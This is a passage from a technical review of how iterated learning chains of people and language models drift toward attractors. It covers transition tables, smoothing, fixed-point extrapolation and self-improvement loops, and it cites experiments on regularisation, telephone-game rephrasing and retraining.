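Ren, Guo and colleagues, in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024), applied this theory to language models. They treat a model as a maximiser and argue that a long enough chain settles on the hypothesis the prior favours most. Griffiths and Kalish derived a weaker result for maximisers, a distribution roughly centred on the favourite. In the two-hypothesis example, maximisers never settle on A for good, because they leave it with probability 0.04 in every generation.

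In one test, Ren and colleagues used a fixed-model chain and a puzzle about which of five objects switch on a light. The model saw a few examples, wrote down a rule, and used it to make examples for the next round. Each object could be "on", "off" or "undetermined", which allows 243 rules. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x7B, and found that the models' probabilities became concentrated on very few rules.

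They then deliberately biased the model by renaming one object "screen" and adding a line to the prompt about turning off the screen after the experiment. This made rules with the screen "off" more likely from the start. They tried six strengths of this bias. When the examples gave only weak evidence against it, rules with the screen off became nearly certain in five of the six chains. Stronger evidence reduced the effect of the bias.

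Rules from chains without a filter also fit the original data less well. After the chain had run, the rules from one version of GPT-3.5 correctly predicted an average of 4.8 of the eight starting examples. The average was 7.7 when a separate program checked each new rule against those examples and the model revised its rule, and 7.0 when the model checked its own rules.

In Ren and colleagues' theory, a filter limits which hypotheses can survive, and the chain settles on whichever remaining hypothesis has the highest prior. They tested this by having a model invent acronyms. Language models tend to favour common words, so the theory predicts that acronyms that are also common words will take over. In a chain that started with ten common words among 20 acronyms, the share of common words rose from 50% to 96%. When a filter let the model see only uncommon words as examples, the share stayed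 at 50%, so the filter stopped the drift but did not reverse it.

A filter can change the end state without ruling out any hypothesis. Suppose a filter in the two-hypothesis example rejects half of the pairs in which both observations match A, and the learner replaces each rejected pair with a new one. If the next learner samples from its posterior and doesn't know about the filter, A's long-run share falls from 60% to 51%. The prior hasn't changed, so a forecaster who knew only the prior would be wrong by nine percentage points.

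Ren and colleagues also tested a retraining loop with inherited weights. A seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model wrote several answers to each prompt, and a second language model, the judge, ranked them by helpfulness. Training then made the highest-ranked answer more likely and the lowest-ranked one less likely, and the updated model wrote the next set of answers. The answers became more helpful by the judge's standards but also much longer. Telling the judge to prefer concise answers slowed the growth in length and kept most of the gain in helpfulness, but demanding extreme brevity made the answers much less helpful.

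The judge may have preferred long answers from the start, so this test does not show how much of the growth came from the model's own prior. The difference matters for forecasting because the judge's bias can change when the developer changes the judge, even if the model stays the same.

### Running a chain to find the prior

If a chain ends at the learner's prior, running the chain also reveals that prior. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, did this with GPT-4. In one task, they told the model a man's current age and asked how long he would live. A program then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan and put it in the next prompt. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each task.

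This is a fixed-model chain in which a program rather than the model produces the data, so the researchers know exactly how the data arise. They estimated that the chains settled after one to eleven rounds, depending on the task. For everyday quantities such as film running times and cake baking times, GPT-4's most common predictions matched those from earlier experiments with people. For the lengths of pharaohs' reigns, which people tend to overestimate, GPT-4's overall distribution was more realistic than theirs.

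The chains could agree with people without having found GPT-4's prior, so a better test is whether the recovered prior predicts the model's answers to new questions. Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4 to judge how strongly a protein affects a gene, and compared its answers with those of a Bayesian calculation. Using the recovered prior in the calculation helped a little compared with using a flat prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely. For proteins that switch a gene on, the calculation's answers had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's under the recovered prior and 0.85 under the flat prior. For proteins that switch a gene off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the flat prior had a slightly smaller average error.

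Zhu and Griffiths treat GPT-4 as a sampler and set its temperature to 1 to match that assumption. Ren and colleagues treat models that learn from examples in a prompt as maximisers. If Ren and colleagues are right, the end of a chain shows an exaggerated version of the prior. The concentration on a few rules in the light puzzle fits maximising, while the broad spread of GPT-4's final answers fits sampling better. The tasks and settings differ too much to tell from these results which view is right.

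The long-run outcome may depend on the temperature. Ren and colleagues found that their chains concentrated faster at lower temperatures. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of the available choices and rescales them. If a learner in the two-hypothesis example does this to its posterior, A's long-run share is 66%, compared with 60% for the sampler and 90% for the maximiser.

### Whether a neural network has a fixed prior

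All of these forecasts assume that the learner has a fixed prior. The screen experiment shows that a small change in a prompt can change what a model favours. Ren and colleagues accept this and define the prior as the model's belief given its instructions. This definition works for a fixed-model chain with a constant prompt, but a prior measured with one prompt may not apply to another. In the light puzzle, they could not measure the prior directly because the model needed at least one example before it could propose a rule.

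Inherited weights raise a more serious problem. Suppose each learner in the two-hypothesis example starts from the previous learner's posterior instead of the original prior. It draws a hypothesis from its current beliefs, produces two observations, and updates on them. On average, the update leaves the probability of A unchanged, so the average over many loops stays at 60%. But each loop becomes increasingly certain of one hypothesis, until about 60% of loops settle permanently on A and 40% on B.

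With a fixed prior, by contrast, every loop would keep switching between A and B. Both designs give the same average and are identical in the first generation, as in *SIGMA*'s comparison of restarted and inherited weights. A retraining loop that restarts from the same base model therefore fits the theory best, provided the training procedure also stays the same.

Another objection is that neural networks may not follow Bayes' rule. Zhu and Griffiths describe Bayesian learning as their key assumption. They cite work that interprets learning from a prompt as a form of Bayesian inference, but they describe neural networks as far from ideal Bayesian learners and warn that ignoring this difference in a retraining loop can lead to model collapse. Their evidence comes from a model with fixed weights, so a prior inferred from prompting may not match the preferences that appear when the same model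 is trained further.

Griffiths and Kalish partly answer this. Their theory describes the problem a learner solves, not the steps it takes, so a network need not calculate posteriors as long as its behaviour comes close to them. They also note that every learning algorithm has a built-in bias, and that one can interpret standard neural network training as a form of maximising. Ren and colleagues similarly argue that the general trends should hold even where the assumptions fail.

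These replies give some support to forecasts of direction, but much less to forecasts of a numerical end state, because the same prior of 0.6 led to long-run shares between 50% and 90% in the examples above, depending on how the learner chose and how much data it saw.

A developer can check the assumption with one generation of measurements. For a sampler with a fixed prior, the probability of moving from B to A divided by the probability of moving from A to B equals the prior odds. In the two-hypothesis example, this ratio is 1.5 with either two or ten observations per generation. For a maximiser, it is 9 with two observations and about 5 with ten. If the ratio changes with the amount of data, the learner is not a sampler with a fixed prior, and the developer is better off estimating the transition matrix directly.

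## Estimating a table of transitions and solving for the long run

A developer who estimates the transition matrix directly doesn't need to know the learner's prior, or whether the learner samples or maximises. Any preference that affects the outcome also affects the counts. The procedure has six steps:

1. List the states that the loop can be in.
2. Start learners in every one of them, including states that the loop has not reached yet.
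3. Run one generation and count how many learners move from each state to each other state.
4. Convert each row of counts into probabilities and smooth them. Smoothing means adding a small amount to every cell and rescaling, so that no transition has a probability of exactly zero.
5. Solve for the stationary distribution.
6. Draw a new set of transitions at random from the recorded ones, with repeats allowed, and redo steps 4 and 5. After thousands of redraws, the spread of the answers gives an interval around the forecast. Statisticians call this bootstrapping.

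In step 5, the stationary distribution s, written as a row of probabilities, satisfies sP = s, where P is the transition matrix, and its entries add up to one. A computer can solve these linear equations quickly even for hundreds of states. Repeatedly multiplying a starting distribution by P also works if the chain approaches a single limit, and it gives a forecast for every generation on the way.

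### An experiment with marbles and words

In *The cognitive roots of regularization in language*, Ferdinand, Kirby and Smith (2017) carried out the whole procedure with 512 people to find out why languages contain so little unpredictable variation. Learners often regularise, meaning they replace a mixture of forms with a single form.

In the simplest condition, marbles1, each person watched ten marbles come out of a container, for example seven blue and three orange, and then produced ten more draws that looked typical of that container. In words1, people saw an object ten times, each time with one of two made-up names, and then named it ten times themselves. The marbles6 and words6 conditions used six containers or six objects at once, which made the task harder.

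The state is the number of times out of ten that one of the two options appears, which gives eleven states, from 0:10 to 10:0. The researchers tested the six ratios from 5:5 to 10:0 and filled in the other five by symmetry, assuming that people change 3:7 into 1:9 as often as 7:3 into 9:1. In the one-item conditions, 32 people saw each ratio, while in the six-item conditions, each of 64 people saw all six.

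The order of the marbles or names also affected what people did. People who dropped the more common option tended to have seen the rarer one early. But each person saw a random order, so its effect averages out and the ratio alone is enough to describe the state. Randomising whatever the state leaves out is a simple way to prevent hidden memory.

*Inductive evolution* (Ferdinand, 2015), a doctoral thesis that includes this experiment, gives an example of one row of such a table. In an earlier marble task, 16 people saw one blue marble and nine orange ones. Eleven of them produced one blue marble again, two produced none and two produced two. The probability of staying at 1:9 is therefore about 0.69 before smoothing.

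The researchers measured variety by entropy. For a ratio in which one option has share p, the entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

The entropy is 1 bit for a 5:5 ratio, 0.88 for 7:3, 0.47 for 9:1 and zero for 10:0. The six starting ratios averaged 0.67 bits.

| Condition | Entropy after one generation | Predicted entropy in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| marbles1 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
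| marbles6 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| words1 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| words6 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

A forecaster who tracked only the average share of each option would have missed most of this. People did not overproduce the more common option on average in any condition, because some dropped the rarer option and others dropped the more common one. If ten people see 6:4, and six of them produce 10:0 while four produce 0:10, the average is still 6:4, but each person's answers no longer vary. In words6, people removed 53% of the variation in one generation, but the average share did not change significantly.

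### Why similar first steps led to different ends

People in marbles6 and words1 removed similar amounts of variety in one generation, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the long-run forecasts differ widely, with the marbles6 chain spending about 40% of its time at 0:10 or 10:0 and the words1 chain about 80%. Ferdinand and colleagues bootstrapped both forecasts with 10,000 redraws, and the 95% intervals for the long-run change in entropy did not overlap.

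The marbles6 chain leaves the extreme states more often than the words1 chain. In words1, 32 people saw an object with the same name ten times, and none ever chose the other name. The average after one generation barely reflects this difference, because only one in six starting ratios was 10:0.

A two-state version with made-up probabilities shows the effect. In it, a ratio is "regular" if it is 0:10 or 10:0 and "mixed" otherwise, and one sixth of the chains start regular.

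| Mixed becomes regular | Regular becomes mixed | Regular after one generation | Regular in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.50 | 38% | 41% |
| 0.27 | 0.07 | 38% | 79% |

In the top row, more mixed ratios become regular, but half of the regular ones become mixed again. In the bottom row, fewer become regular, but most of the regular ones stay regular. The two effects cancel out in the first generation but not later, when many more chains are in a regular state.

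The same difference explains why words1 and words6 change places. People in words6 removed far more variety in one generation than people in words1, but they also left the extremes more often. The words6 chain therefore gets close to its limit early, while the words1 chain keeps collecting at the extremes and ends up with less variety.

### How much of the forecast comes from smoothing

Since nobody in words1 left 10:0, the unsmoothed table has two absorbing states, 10:0 and 0:10. Every chain would eventually reach one of them, so the long-run entropy would be zero. The predicted 0.16 bits therefore comes entirely from the smoothing.

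Ferdinand and colleagues added 1/121 to each of the eleven probabilities in a row and then rescaled the row. Each empty cell becomes 1/132, so the ten empty cells in the 10:0 row together give a 7.6% chance of leaving 10:0 in each generation. In effect, the smoothed chain has a 1/12 chance of replacing the learner's answer with one of the eleven ratios picked at random.

Smoothing also affects how fast the influence of the chain's starting point fades. Mixing in a random ratio with probability 1/12 multiplies every eigenvalue except the largest by 11/12. A table with two absorbing states has a second eigenvalue of 1, which smoothing lowers to 0.917. This matches the 0.92 that Ferdinand reports for words1, so the predicted speed also comes from the smoothing. Multiplying every reported eigenvalue except the largest by 12/11 removes the effect.

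| Condition | Second eigenvalue, smoothed | Smoothing removed | Half-life in generations, smoothed | Smoothing removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| marbles6 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| marbles1 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| words6 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 4.0 | 7.9 |
| words1 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 8.3 | never |

The "never" for words1 refers to which of the two names has won, because without smoothing, a chain that reaches 10:0 never switches to 0:10. Both states have zero entropy, so the average entropy can settle much sooner.

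The long-run entropy forecast for words1 depends heavily on the smoothing method. It would have been equally reasonable to add 1/121 of a person to each count instead of adding 1/121 to each probability. With 32 people in the row, the chance of leaving 10:0 would then have been 0.26% instead of 7.6%, and by a rough calculation the long-run entropy for words1 would have fallen below 0.01 bits. The ranking depends less on the smoothing. With less smoothing, the words1 forecast approaches zero, while the words6 forecast stays higher because some people in words6 did leave the extremes.

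Some smoothing is necessary because 32 people all staying in a state does not prove that leaving it is impossible. Bootstrapping does not solve this problem, since resampling 32 people who stayed can only produce people who stayed. The forecaster can solve the table with several amounts of smoothing and see how much the answer changes. If it changes a lot, as in words1, the remedy is to start more learners in the states whose exit probabilities are uncertain.

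### Comparison with chains of real learners

Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, had already run real chains on the task that words6 copies. In each of ten chains, five students in turn learned two names for each of six objects, and each student's answers set the name ratios for the next student. By the fourth generation, every object in every chain had only one name left.

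The table for words6 therefore predicts the right direction but too much variety, 0.24 bits where Reali and Griffiths observed zero. Smoothing accounts for part of the gap, because it gives every ratio at least a 6.8% chance of being mixed in the next generation, whatever the learner saw. If the 60 ratios in the ten chains were independent, the probability that none was mixed would be at most about 1.4%.

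The choice of state probably accounts for more. The table treats each object separately, but each student learned six at once, so the real state is the set of six ratios. Ferdinand counts 46,656 possible sets, even when each ratio can take only the six values tested. As a chain proceeds, all six objects become more regular, and this may change how people treat any one of them. In Ferdinand's test with marbles, people who saw six containers with a 10:0 ratio responded significantly differently from those who saw one 10:0 container among five mixed ones. Ferdinand concludes that the table may underestimate how likely a chain is to stay at 10:0.

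This weakens the claim that words1 ends up with less variety than words6. The ranking follows from the two tables, but the actual chains on the six-object task lost all their variety within four generations. The comparison isn't exact, because Reali and Griffiths tested students in a laboratory with spoken words, while Ferdinand and colleagues tested people online with written ones.

Reali and Griffiths also fitted a Bayesian model to their chains, which offers another way to fill in transitions that no learner made. The model's one fitted parameter describes how strongly the learner's prior favours extreme ratios. For learners that sample from their posterior, the fitted value implies a 1.8% chance of leaving 10:0 per generation and a long-run entropy of about 0.05 bits. This is much closer to what the chains showed than the table's 0.24 bits, but they fitted the model to those same chains,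 so the agreement is not an independent test. Unlike a table, this approach also relies on the Bayesian model being roughly right.

Another of their experiments shows why some learners need to start at the extreme states. People watched ten coin flips and predicted ten more, and their predictions determined the flips the next person saw. All ten chains started from a 9:1 ratio, and nine moved toward an even split. In the tenth, the first person predicted ten tails, and everyone after that also predicted extreme ratios, perhaps because ten tails in a row suggested a trick coin. A forecaster who started learners only at mixed ratios would not have found this second attractor.

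Even a close repeat of the same task can produce a different forecast. Ferdinand's earlier marble experiment differed from marbles1 mainly in using a single pair of colours and in how it placed the answers on the screen. In both, the entropy after one generation did not differ significantly from the starting value. The predicted limits were 0.83 bits for the earlier experiment and 0.61 for marbles1, so the earlier chain would gain variety and the marbles1 chain would lose a little. Most rows of the earlier table came from only 16 people, and Ferdinand gave no intervals for these limits, so chance may explain some of the difference.

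Ferdinand suggests checking a predicted stationary distribution by starting a new group of learners from it. If the prediction is correct, one more generation should produce the same distribution. This takes little work, but it is a weak test for a slow chain. If no learners leave 10:0 or 0:10, any division of learners between those two states stays the same, so a wrong forecast would also pass.

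### Starting only from the present state

As the two-state example showed, one generation of runs from a single state gives no information about how often a loop returns to that state. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) analyses a mathematical model of AI agents with the same problem. Its figures come from calculation and simulation, not from real AI agents.

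In the model, a series of agents passes along a piece of work that is either correct or corrupted. Each agent introduces a new error with probability g. If the work was already corrupted, a check catches the problem with probability r. The probability m(t) that the work is corrupted after t steps follows the equation

m(t+1) = g + (1 − g)(1 − r) m(t).

If the work starts out clean, m(0) is zero, so the term that contains r disappears and m(1) equals g whatever the catch rate is. The table shows three pipelines with g = 0.1.

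| Catch rate (r) | Corrupted after 1 step | After 5 steps | After 25 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 41% | 93% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 29% | 36% | 36% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 16% | 16% | 16% |

Anand and Singh simulated 50,000 chains for each pipeline, and the corruption rates after one step were 10.0%, 9.9% and 10.2%.

The pipelines differ only in how they treat corrupted work, so the developer has to deliberately give the agents some to measure the difference. After one step, 100% of it is still corrupted in the pipeline without a check, 82% in the pipeline with a catch rate of 0.2, and 46% in the pipeline with a catch rate of 0.6. In the last pipeline, corrupted work therefore becomes clean with probability 0.54. Since clean work becomes corrupted with probability 0.10, the long-run share of corrupted work is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.54), or 16%.

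Measuring from both starts can still give a wrong forecast if a check becomes faulty without anyone noticing. In Anand and Singh's main example, a faulty tool catches only a fifth as many errors as usual. If that happened to the pipeline with a catch rate of 0.6, the rate would drop to 0.12 and the long-run share of corrupted work would rise from 16% to 48%. A developer who took all the measurements while the tool was working properly would forecast 16%. The state therefore has to include the tool's condition, and the developer has to start some runs with a faulty tool.

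### What the procedure would take for a language model

A forecaster who groups a language model's possible texts into a few states, such as answers with and without a caveat, should vary the starting texts within each state. When Geng and colleagues ran 50-step rephrasing chains from 450 starting sentences, longer sentences usually led to more distinct outputs. The correlation reached 0.64 for GPT-4o mini on sentences from book summaries but was close to zero in several other cases. A forecaster who used only short starting sentences could therefore get an unrepresentative row in the transition table.

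The number of samples needed per starting text depends on the decoding method. Under greedy decoding, the model always takes the most probable next token, so repeating a call should give almost the same output and one call per text is enough. The forecaster still needs many different starting texts, because the chains can end in different places. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, greedy chains usually settled on one sentence or a short cycle. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". If many such cycles exist, there is no single stationary distribution. Random sampling requires many calls per starting text, and in the experiments its chains took longer to repeat themselves.

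Starting states are easy to create in a fixed-model chain, because the state is the text that goes into the next call. The developer can collect texts that are already in each state, such as answers without caveats, or edit texts to put them there, such as by deleting the caveats. Edited texts may differ from those the loop would produce, for instance if deleting a caveat leaves an abrupt ending. Where both kinds of text are available, the developer can check whether they change state equally often. Edited text may be the only option for a state that the loop has never reached.

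The number of runs needed depends on the rarest transition that matters. An estimate based on 100 observed transitions has a relative standard error of about 10%, so estimating a transition with probability p to that precision takes about 100/p runs. In the caveat example, the probability of losing a caveat was 0.02 and the probability of regaining one was 0.005, so the estimates would take about 5,000 runs from answers with a caveat and 20,000 from answers without one.

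For a fixed total number of runs, the estimate of the ratio between two probabilities is most accurate when the runs are split in inverse proportion to the square roots of those probabilities. Here, answers without a caveat should get twice as many runs. With 10,000 runs from answers with a caveat and 20,000 from answers without one, the developer would expect about 200 losses and 100 recoveries. The 95% interval for the long-run share without caveats would be about 76% to 84%. Each of the 30,000 short model calls should have its own random seed.

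Transitions are much more expensive to measure in a retraining loop, because each one requires a training run. The state might be the share of a model's answers that lack a caveat, in steps of 10%. To create the starting states, the developer would build eleven training sets with shares from 0% to 100%, train models on each, and measure the share in their answers. If each model inherits its predecessor's weights, the developer also needs a starting model in each state, which is harder to produce than a training set.

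Sampling thousands of answers from one trained model measures that model's state accurately but still gives only one transition. With 32 training runs per state, as in words1, the table would take 352 runs, while running the loop itself for fifty generations would take only fifty runs. The 352 runs could happen in parallel and would cover every starting state, but they would not save computing.

The developer needs far fewer training runs if models trained on the same data turn out nearly alike. One or two runs per state are then enough to show how the next share depends on the present one. The developer can draw a curve through those points and look for the share that stays the same from one generation to the next.

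## Extrapolating a single score to its fixed point

If that curve is close to a straight line, two numbers are enough to describe it. The method works for any score on a numerical scale, such as the toxicity or length of a text. The forecaster starts the loop from a range of scores, runs one generation, and fits the line

next = a + b × present,

where a is the intercept and b is the slope. As in the two-state example, setting "next" equal to "present" gives the fixed point, the score that one more generation leaves unchanged. It equals a/(1 − b), and the score approaches it if b is between −1 and 1.

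This takes much less data than a full transition table, because every run helps to estimate the same two numbers. Its weakness is that it divides by 1 − b, so a small error in the slope b changes the answer greatly when b is close to one. The table keeps a at 0.5 and starts the loop from a score of 1.

| Slope (b) | Score after 1 generation | After 50 | Fixed point | Half-life in generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
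| 0.92 | 1.42 | 6.2 | 6.25 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 1.45 | 9.3 | 10 | 14 |
| 0.98 | 1.48 | 16.3 | 25 | 34 |

The scores after one generation are almost the same, but the largest fixed point is four times the smallest.

The choice of starting scores can reduce this problem. If the starting scores average m and rise by an average of d in one generation, the formula for the fixed point becomes

m + d/(1 − b).

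An error in the slope therefore shifts the estimated fixed point in proportion to d, the average change in score. If the starting scores average 1 and rise by an average of 0.45, slopes from 0.92 to 0.98 give fixed points from 6.6 to 23.5. If the starting scores average 9.5 and rise by an average of 0.025, the same slopes give fixed points from 9.8 to 10.8. The forecaster should include some starting scores that are low enough to rise and some that are high enough to fall, so that the fixed point lies within the data.

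### The telephone-game experiments

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Perez, Kovač and colleagues used a version of this method on fixed-model chains. They tested six models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B) on three tasks: rephrasing a text, taking inspiration from it to write a new one, and continuing it. The 20 starting texts came from scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. They ran five chains of 50 generations for each combination of model, task and text, for a total of 1,800 chains.

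Software scored every text for toxicity (from 0 to 1), positivity (from −1 to 1), difficulty (roughly the years of schooling a reader needs), and length (in characters).

For each model, task and property, Perez and colleagues fitted a line that predicts the score at generation 50 from the score of the starting text:

score at generation 50 = I + s × starting score.

The attractor's position is defined as I/(1 − s) and its strength as 1 − s, where I is the fitted line's intercept and s is its slope. A strength of 1 means the starting score has no influence on the final one, and a strength of 0 means differences between starting scores persist in full. All 72 lines had slopes between −1 and 1, so every combination had an attractor in this sense.

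Their line covers 50 generations in one step. If the same straight line with slope b applied at every generation, s would equal b⁵⁰, so b = 0.95 would give a strength of 1 − s = 0.92. The position would be the same whether it was calculated from the one-generation line or the 50-generation line. Using the whole chain makes the position less sensitive to errors, because s is usually much further from 1 than b is. But it requires running all 50 generations, so the main results describe where the chains went and are not forecasts from early data.

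Tasks that allowed more freedom had stronger attractors. "Continue" had the strongest and "rephrase" the weakest, and the difference in strength was between 0.22 and 0.42 (95% interval). One starting text was an angry message to a former friend. After 50 generations of rephrasing by GPT-3.5, it was still a message ending a friendship, but after 50 generations of continuation it had become a tribute to someone who had died. Perez and colleagues confirmed the pattern by asking Llama3-8B for changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". More freedom strengthened the attractors for every property except length.

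Toxicity had the strongest attractors of the four properties, and in most chains it quickly fell to almost zero. Difficulty often barely changed in the first generation but changed a great deal over the whole chain.

The ranking of two models can also reverse over generations. In one "take inspiration" example, Mistral-7B's text was less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one generation, but Llama3-8B's was much less toxic after nine. A developer who chose between them from a single output would have picked the wrong one for a long chain. The example comes from one starting text with five chains per model, so it shows that reversals happen but not how often.

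The ranking of two models can reverse over generations even if each model's score follows a straight-line rule. Suppose one model follows next = 0.10 + 0.5 × present and another follows next = 0.01 + 0.8 × present. From a toxicity of 0.8, their scores after one generation are 0.50 and 0.65, but their fixed points are 0.20 and 0.05. The second model's score falls below the first's at generation 8. A developer who measured one generation from a single text would be misled about which model ends up less toxic. With one generation from several texts with different scores, the developer could work out both lines and predict the reversal.

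Perez and colleagues tested one forecast by refitting the lines to only the first ten generations of each chain and comparing the predicted attractors with the scores at generation 50. The scores had moved toward the predicted attractors, and the researchers concluded that the method works. But they judged the match by eye from a plot and gave no figure for the error. One predicted attractor fell outside the range of the plot. The forecast also used ten generations of data rather than one, and it was tested on the same chains used for the fit. The test is reasonable evidence that the method predicts the direction of drift, but it doesn't show how accurate the predicted attractors are.

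### Tests with newer models

Newer models have replaced all six, so the positions Perez and colleagues measured are of historical interest. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran a similar experiment with Gemini 3.0 Flash. They wrote ten texts that gave the same facts about artificial sweeteners with different degrees of certainty, from very tentative to absolute. Each model call passed the important parts of the text on to the next. They ran 100 chains of 100 generations from each text and scored assertiveness from 0 to 10.

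The ten texts' average scores started up to 4.81 points apart and ended within 0.60 points of each other, at around 4.4. Tentative texts became more assertive and assertive texts less so, as expected from a line with a single fixed point. The starting text still had a small effect, since the more assertive half of the texts began 3.06 points above the other half and finished 0.25 points above it. The ratio of these gaps, 0.08, roughly corresponds to s, so the strength over 100 generations is about 0.92. The experiment supports the idea of a fixed point in a recent model, but it covers one topic and one instruction, and Ghafouri and Ferrara did not try to forecast the endpoint from early generations.

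Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate controversial topics for 20 turns and converted each response into a list of 384 numbers instead of a single score. When two copies of the same model debated, their final responses fell in a region separate from every other model's. When different models debated, their responses moved toward each other, but unequally. Claude Haiku 4.5 pulled its partners' responses strongly toward its own, which moved little, while GPT-4.1 nano's responses moved easily.

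When Perez and colleagues alternated Mistral-7B with Llama3-8B, the mixed chain's attractor often, but not always, lay between those of the two models. Averaging the two models' attractors can therefore give a poor forecast, as it can for mixed chains of Bayesian learners.

Drift depends on the prompt as well as the model. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the same model reached a stable state when it repeatedly paraphrased a text but not when it repeatedly negated one. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) found that distortion built up over chains of translations and that careful prompting reduced it. A fitted line or a measured prior may therefore not apply to a different prompt.

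### Where a straight line fails

The most serious failure occurs when scores cluster around more than one value. In Perez and colleagues' experiment, the positivity scores of texts from Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B had two peaks, while those of the other models had one. The regression still gave a single position for each model and task. Suppose half of the chains end at +0.8 and half at −0.8, whatever their starting text. The fitted slope is then zero, so the method reports an attractor of maximum strength at a score of 0, where no chain ends. Strength measures how little the chains' final scores depend on their starting scores, not how close the final scores are to one another.

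Two attractors can also arise when the response to the present score is curved. Here is a made-up example for positivity:

| Present score | Score after 1 generation |
|---|---|
| −0.8 | −0.7 |
| −0.4 | −0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 |

A straight line through these four points has a slope of 0.95 and a fixed point of 0, but texts at 0.4 and −0.4 move away from zero. Separate lines fitted to the negative and positive scores each have a slope of 0.5, with fixed points at −0.6 and +0.6. The forecaster can see this problem in a single generation of data by plotting the points before trusting the line, or by using a transition table with separate states for low and high scores.

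Cycles cause a different error. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase English sentences for 15 rounds and found that each text tended to resemble the one from two rounds earlier. The pattern persisted when they switched between models or prompts. If a text alternates between 100 and 120 characters, the line is next = 220 − present. Its slope is −1 and its fixed point is 110 characters, a length the text never has. The forecaster can detect the cycle by comparing each score with the one from two generations earlier.

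Newer models also fall into cycles. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked models, mainly Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, to repeatedly change a short program over 300 steps. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a program structure that had already appeared. Short cycles and repeats of the same program were the most common patterns. A conventional method that replaces random parts of the program did not converge in a comparable way.

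The wording can cycle without affecting the score. The two prologue sentences that Geng and colleagues saw alternating differ only in "begin" and "start", which have the same number of letters. That cycle doesn't change the length, so a forecaster who tracks only length can ignore it.

A score can also jump. When Mistral-7B repeatedly continued a text about making the board game xiangqi accessible, the number of hashtags rose from 12 to 283 in a single generation. A line fitted to the earlier generations would not have predicted this. By generation 45, the text consisted only of hashtags and short descriptions of them. Perez and colleagues removed the hashtags before their main analysis, which was sensible for comparing models, but a developer who runs such a chain would still get them in the output.

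A score that combines items lost at different rates is also hard to extrapolate. Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked 26 pieces of information in a news story. About nine remained after 100 generations, and most of the losses came in the first 20. Hedges and claims had a half-life of one generation, while dates, vote counts and people's names had half-lives of 7 to 57. The total falls quickly at first, as the fragile items disappear, and then slowly, as the durable ones do. A line fitted to the early generations would therefore predict that the losses stop sooner than they do. Fitting a separate line to each kind of information would give better predictions.

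### Estimating the slope from a single run

A developer with only one retraining loop may not have a range of starting scores to compare. If the linear relationship holds, each change in the score is b times the previous change, so the developer can estimate the slope b by dividing one generation's change by the previous generation's. The total remaining change is then the latest change multiplied by b/(1 − b).

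*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) applies this idea to a retraining loop with LLaMA-2. Over ten generations, the changes shrank roughly in proportion to e^(−0.18n), where n is the generation number. At that rate, which corresponds to a slope of 0.84, the loop would complete 95% of its total change by generation 17. The measurements stop at generation 10, so they do not test this prediction. The paper treats generation 10 as the attractor, although by its own fit only 83% of the total change had occurred by then.

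Even a line that fits well can omit a steady push. *Drift No More?* (2025) models how far a conversation drifts from its intended course and defines the equilibrium as the level at which the expected change is zero. Its bound on the remaining error also divides by one minus the slope, so with a slope of 0.95, an unmodelled push of 0.1 per turn could shift the long-run level by 2. The paper presents the formula as a way to interpret drift and doesn't claim that it fully describes real conversations.

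### Self-improvement and the solver-verifier gap

Some retraining loops train a model on the best of its own answers. *Theoretical Modeling of LLM Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to predict where such a loop stops improving. In each round, the model writes 16 answers to every problem and scores them itself. It discards the low-scoring answers and trains on the remaining one with the highest length-adjusted probability under the model.

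They measure ability by uncertainty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to an answer. Solver uncertainty, S, is the average for ordinary answers, and verifier uncertainty, V, is the average for the selected ones. The gap, G = S − V, drives the improvement. Sun and colleagues assume that both uncertainties fall at rates that depend on the gap in a straight line:

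rate of change of S = −α(kG − c)

rate of change of V = −β(kG − c)

Here α, β, k and c are constants, and α is larger than β because the solver improves faster. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap's own rate of change is also a straight line in G. The gap therefore shrinks exponentially toward c/k, where improvement stops. The final solver uncertainty is

S(final) = S(start) − α/(α − β) × (G(start) − c/k).

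The fraction α/(α − β) causes the same difficulty as dividing by 1 − b. Suppose the gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1. The solver's uncertainty falls by 0.45 if α is three times β, but by 3 if β is 90% of α. The forecast is very sensitive to α and β when the solver and verifier improve at similar speeds.

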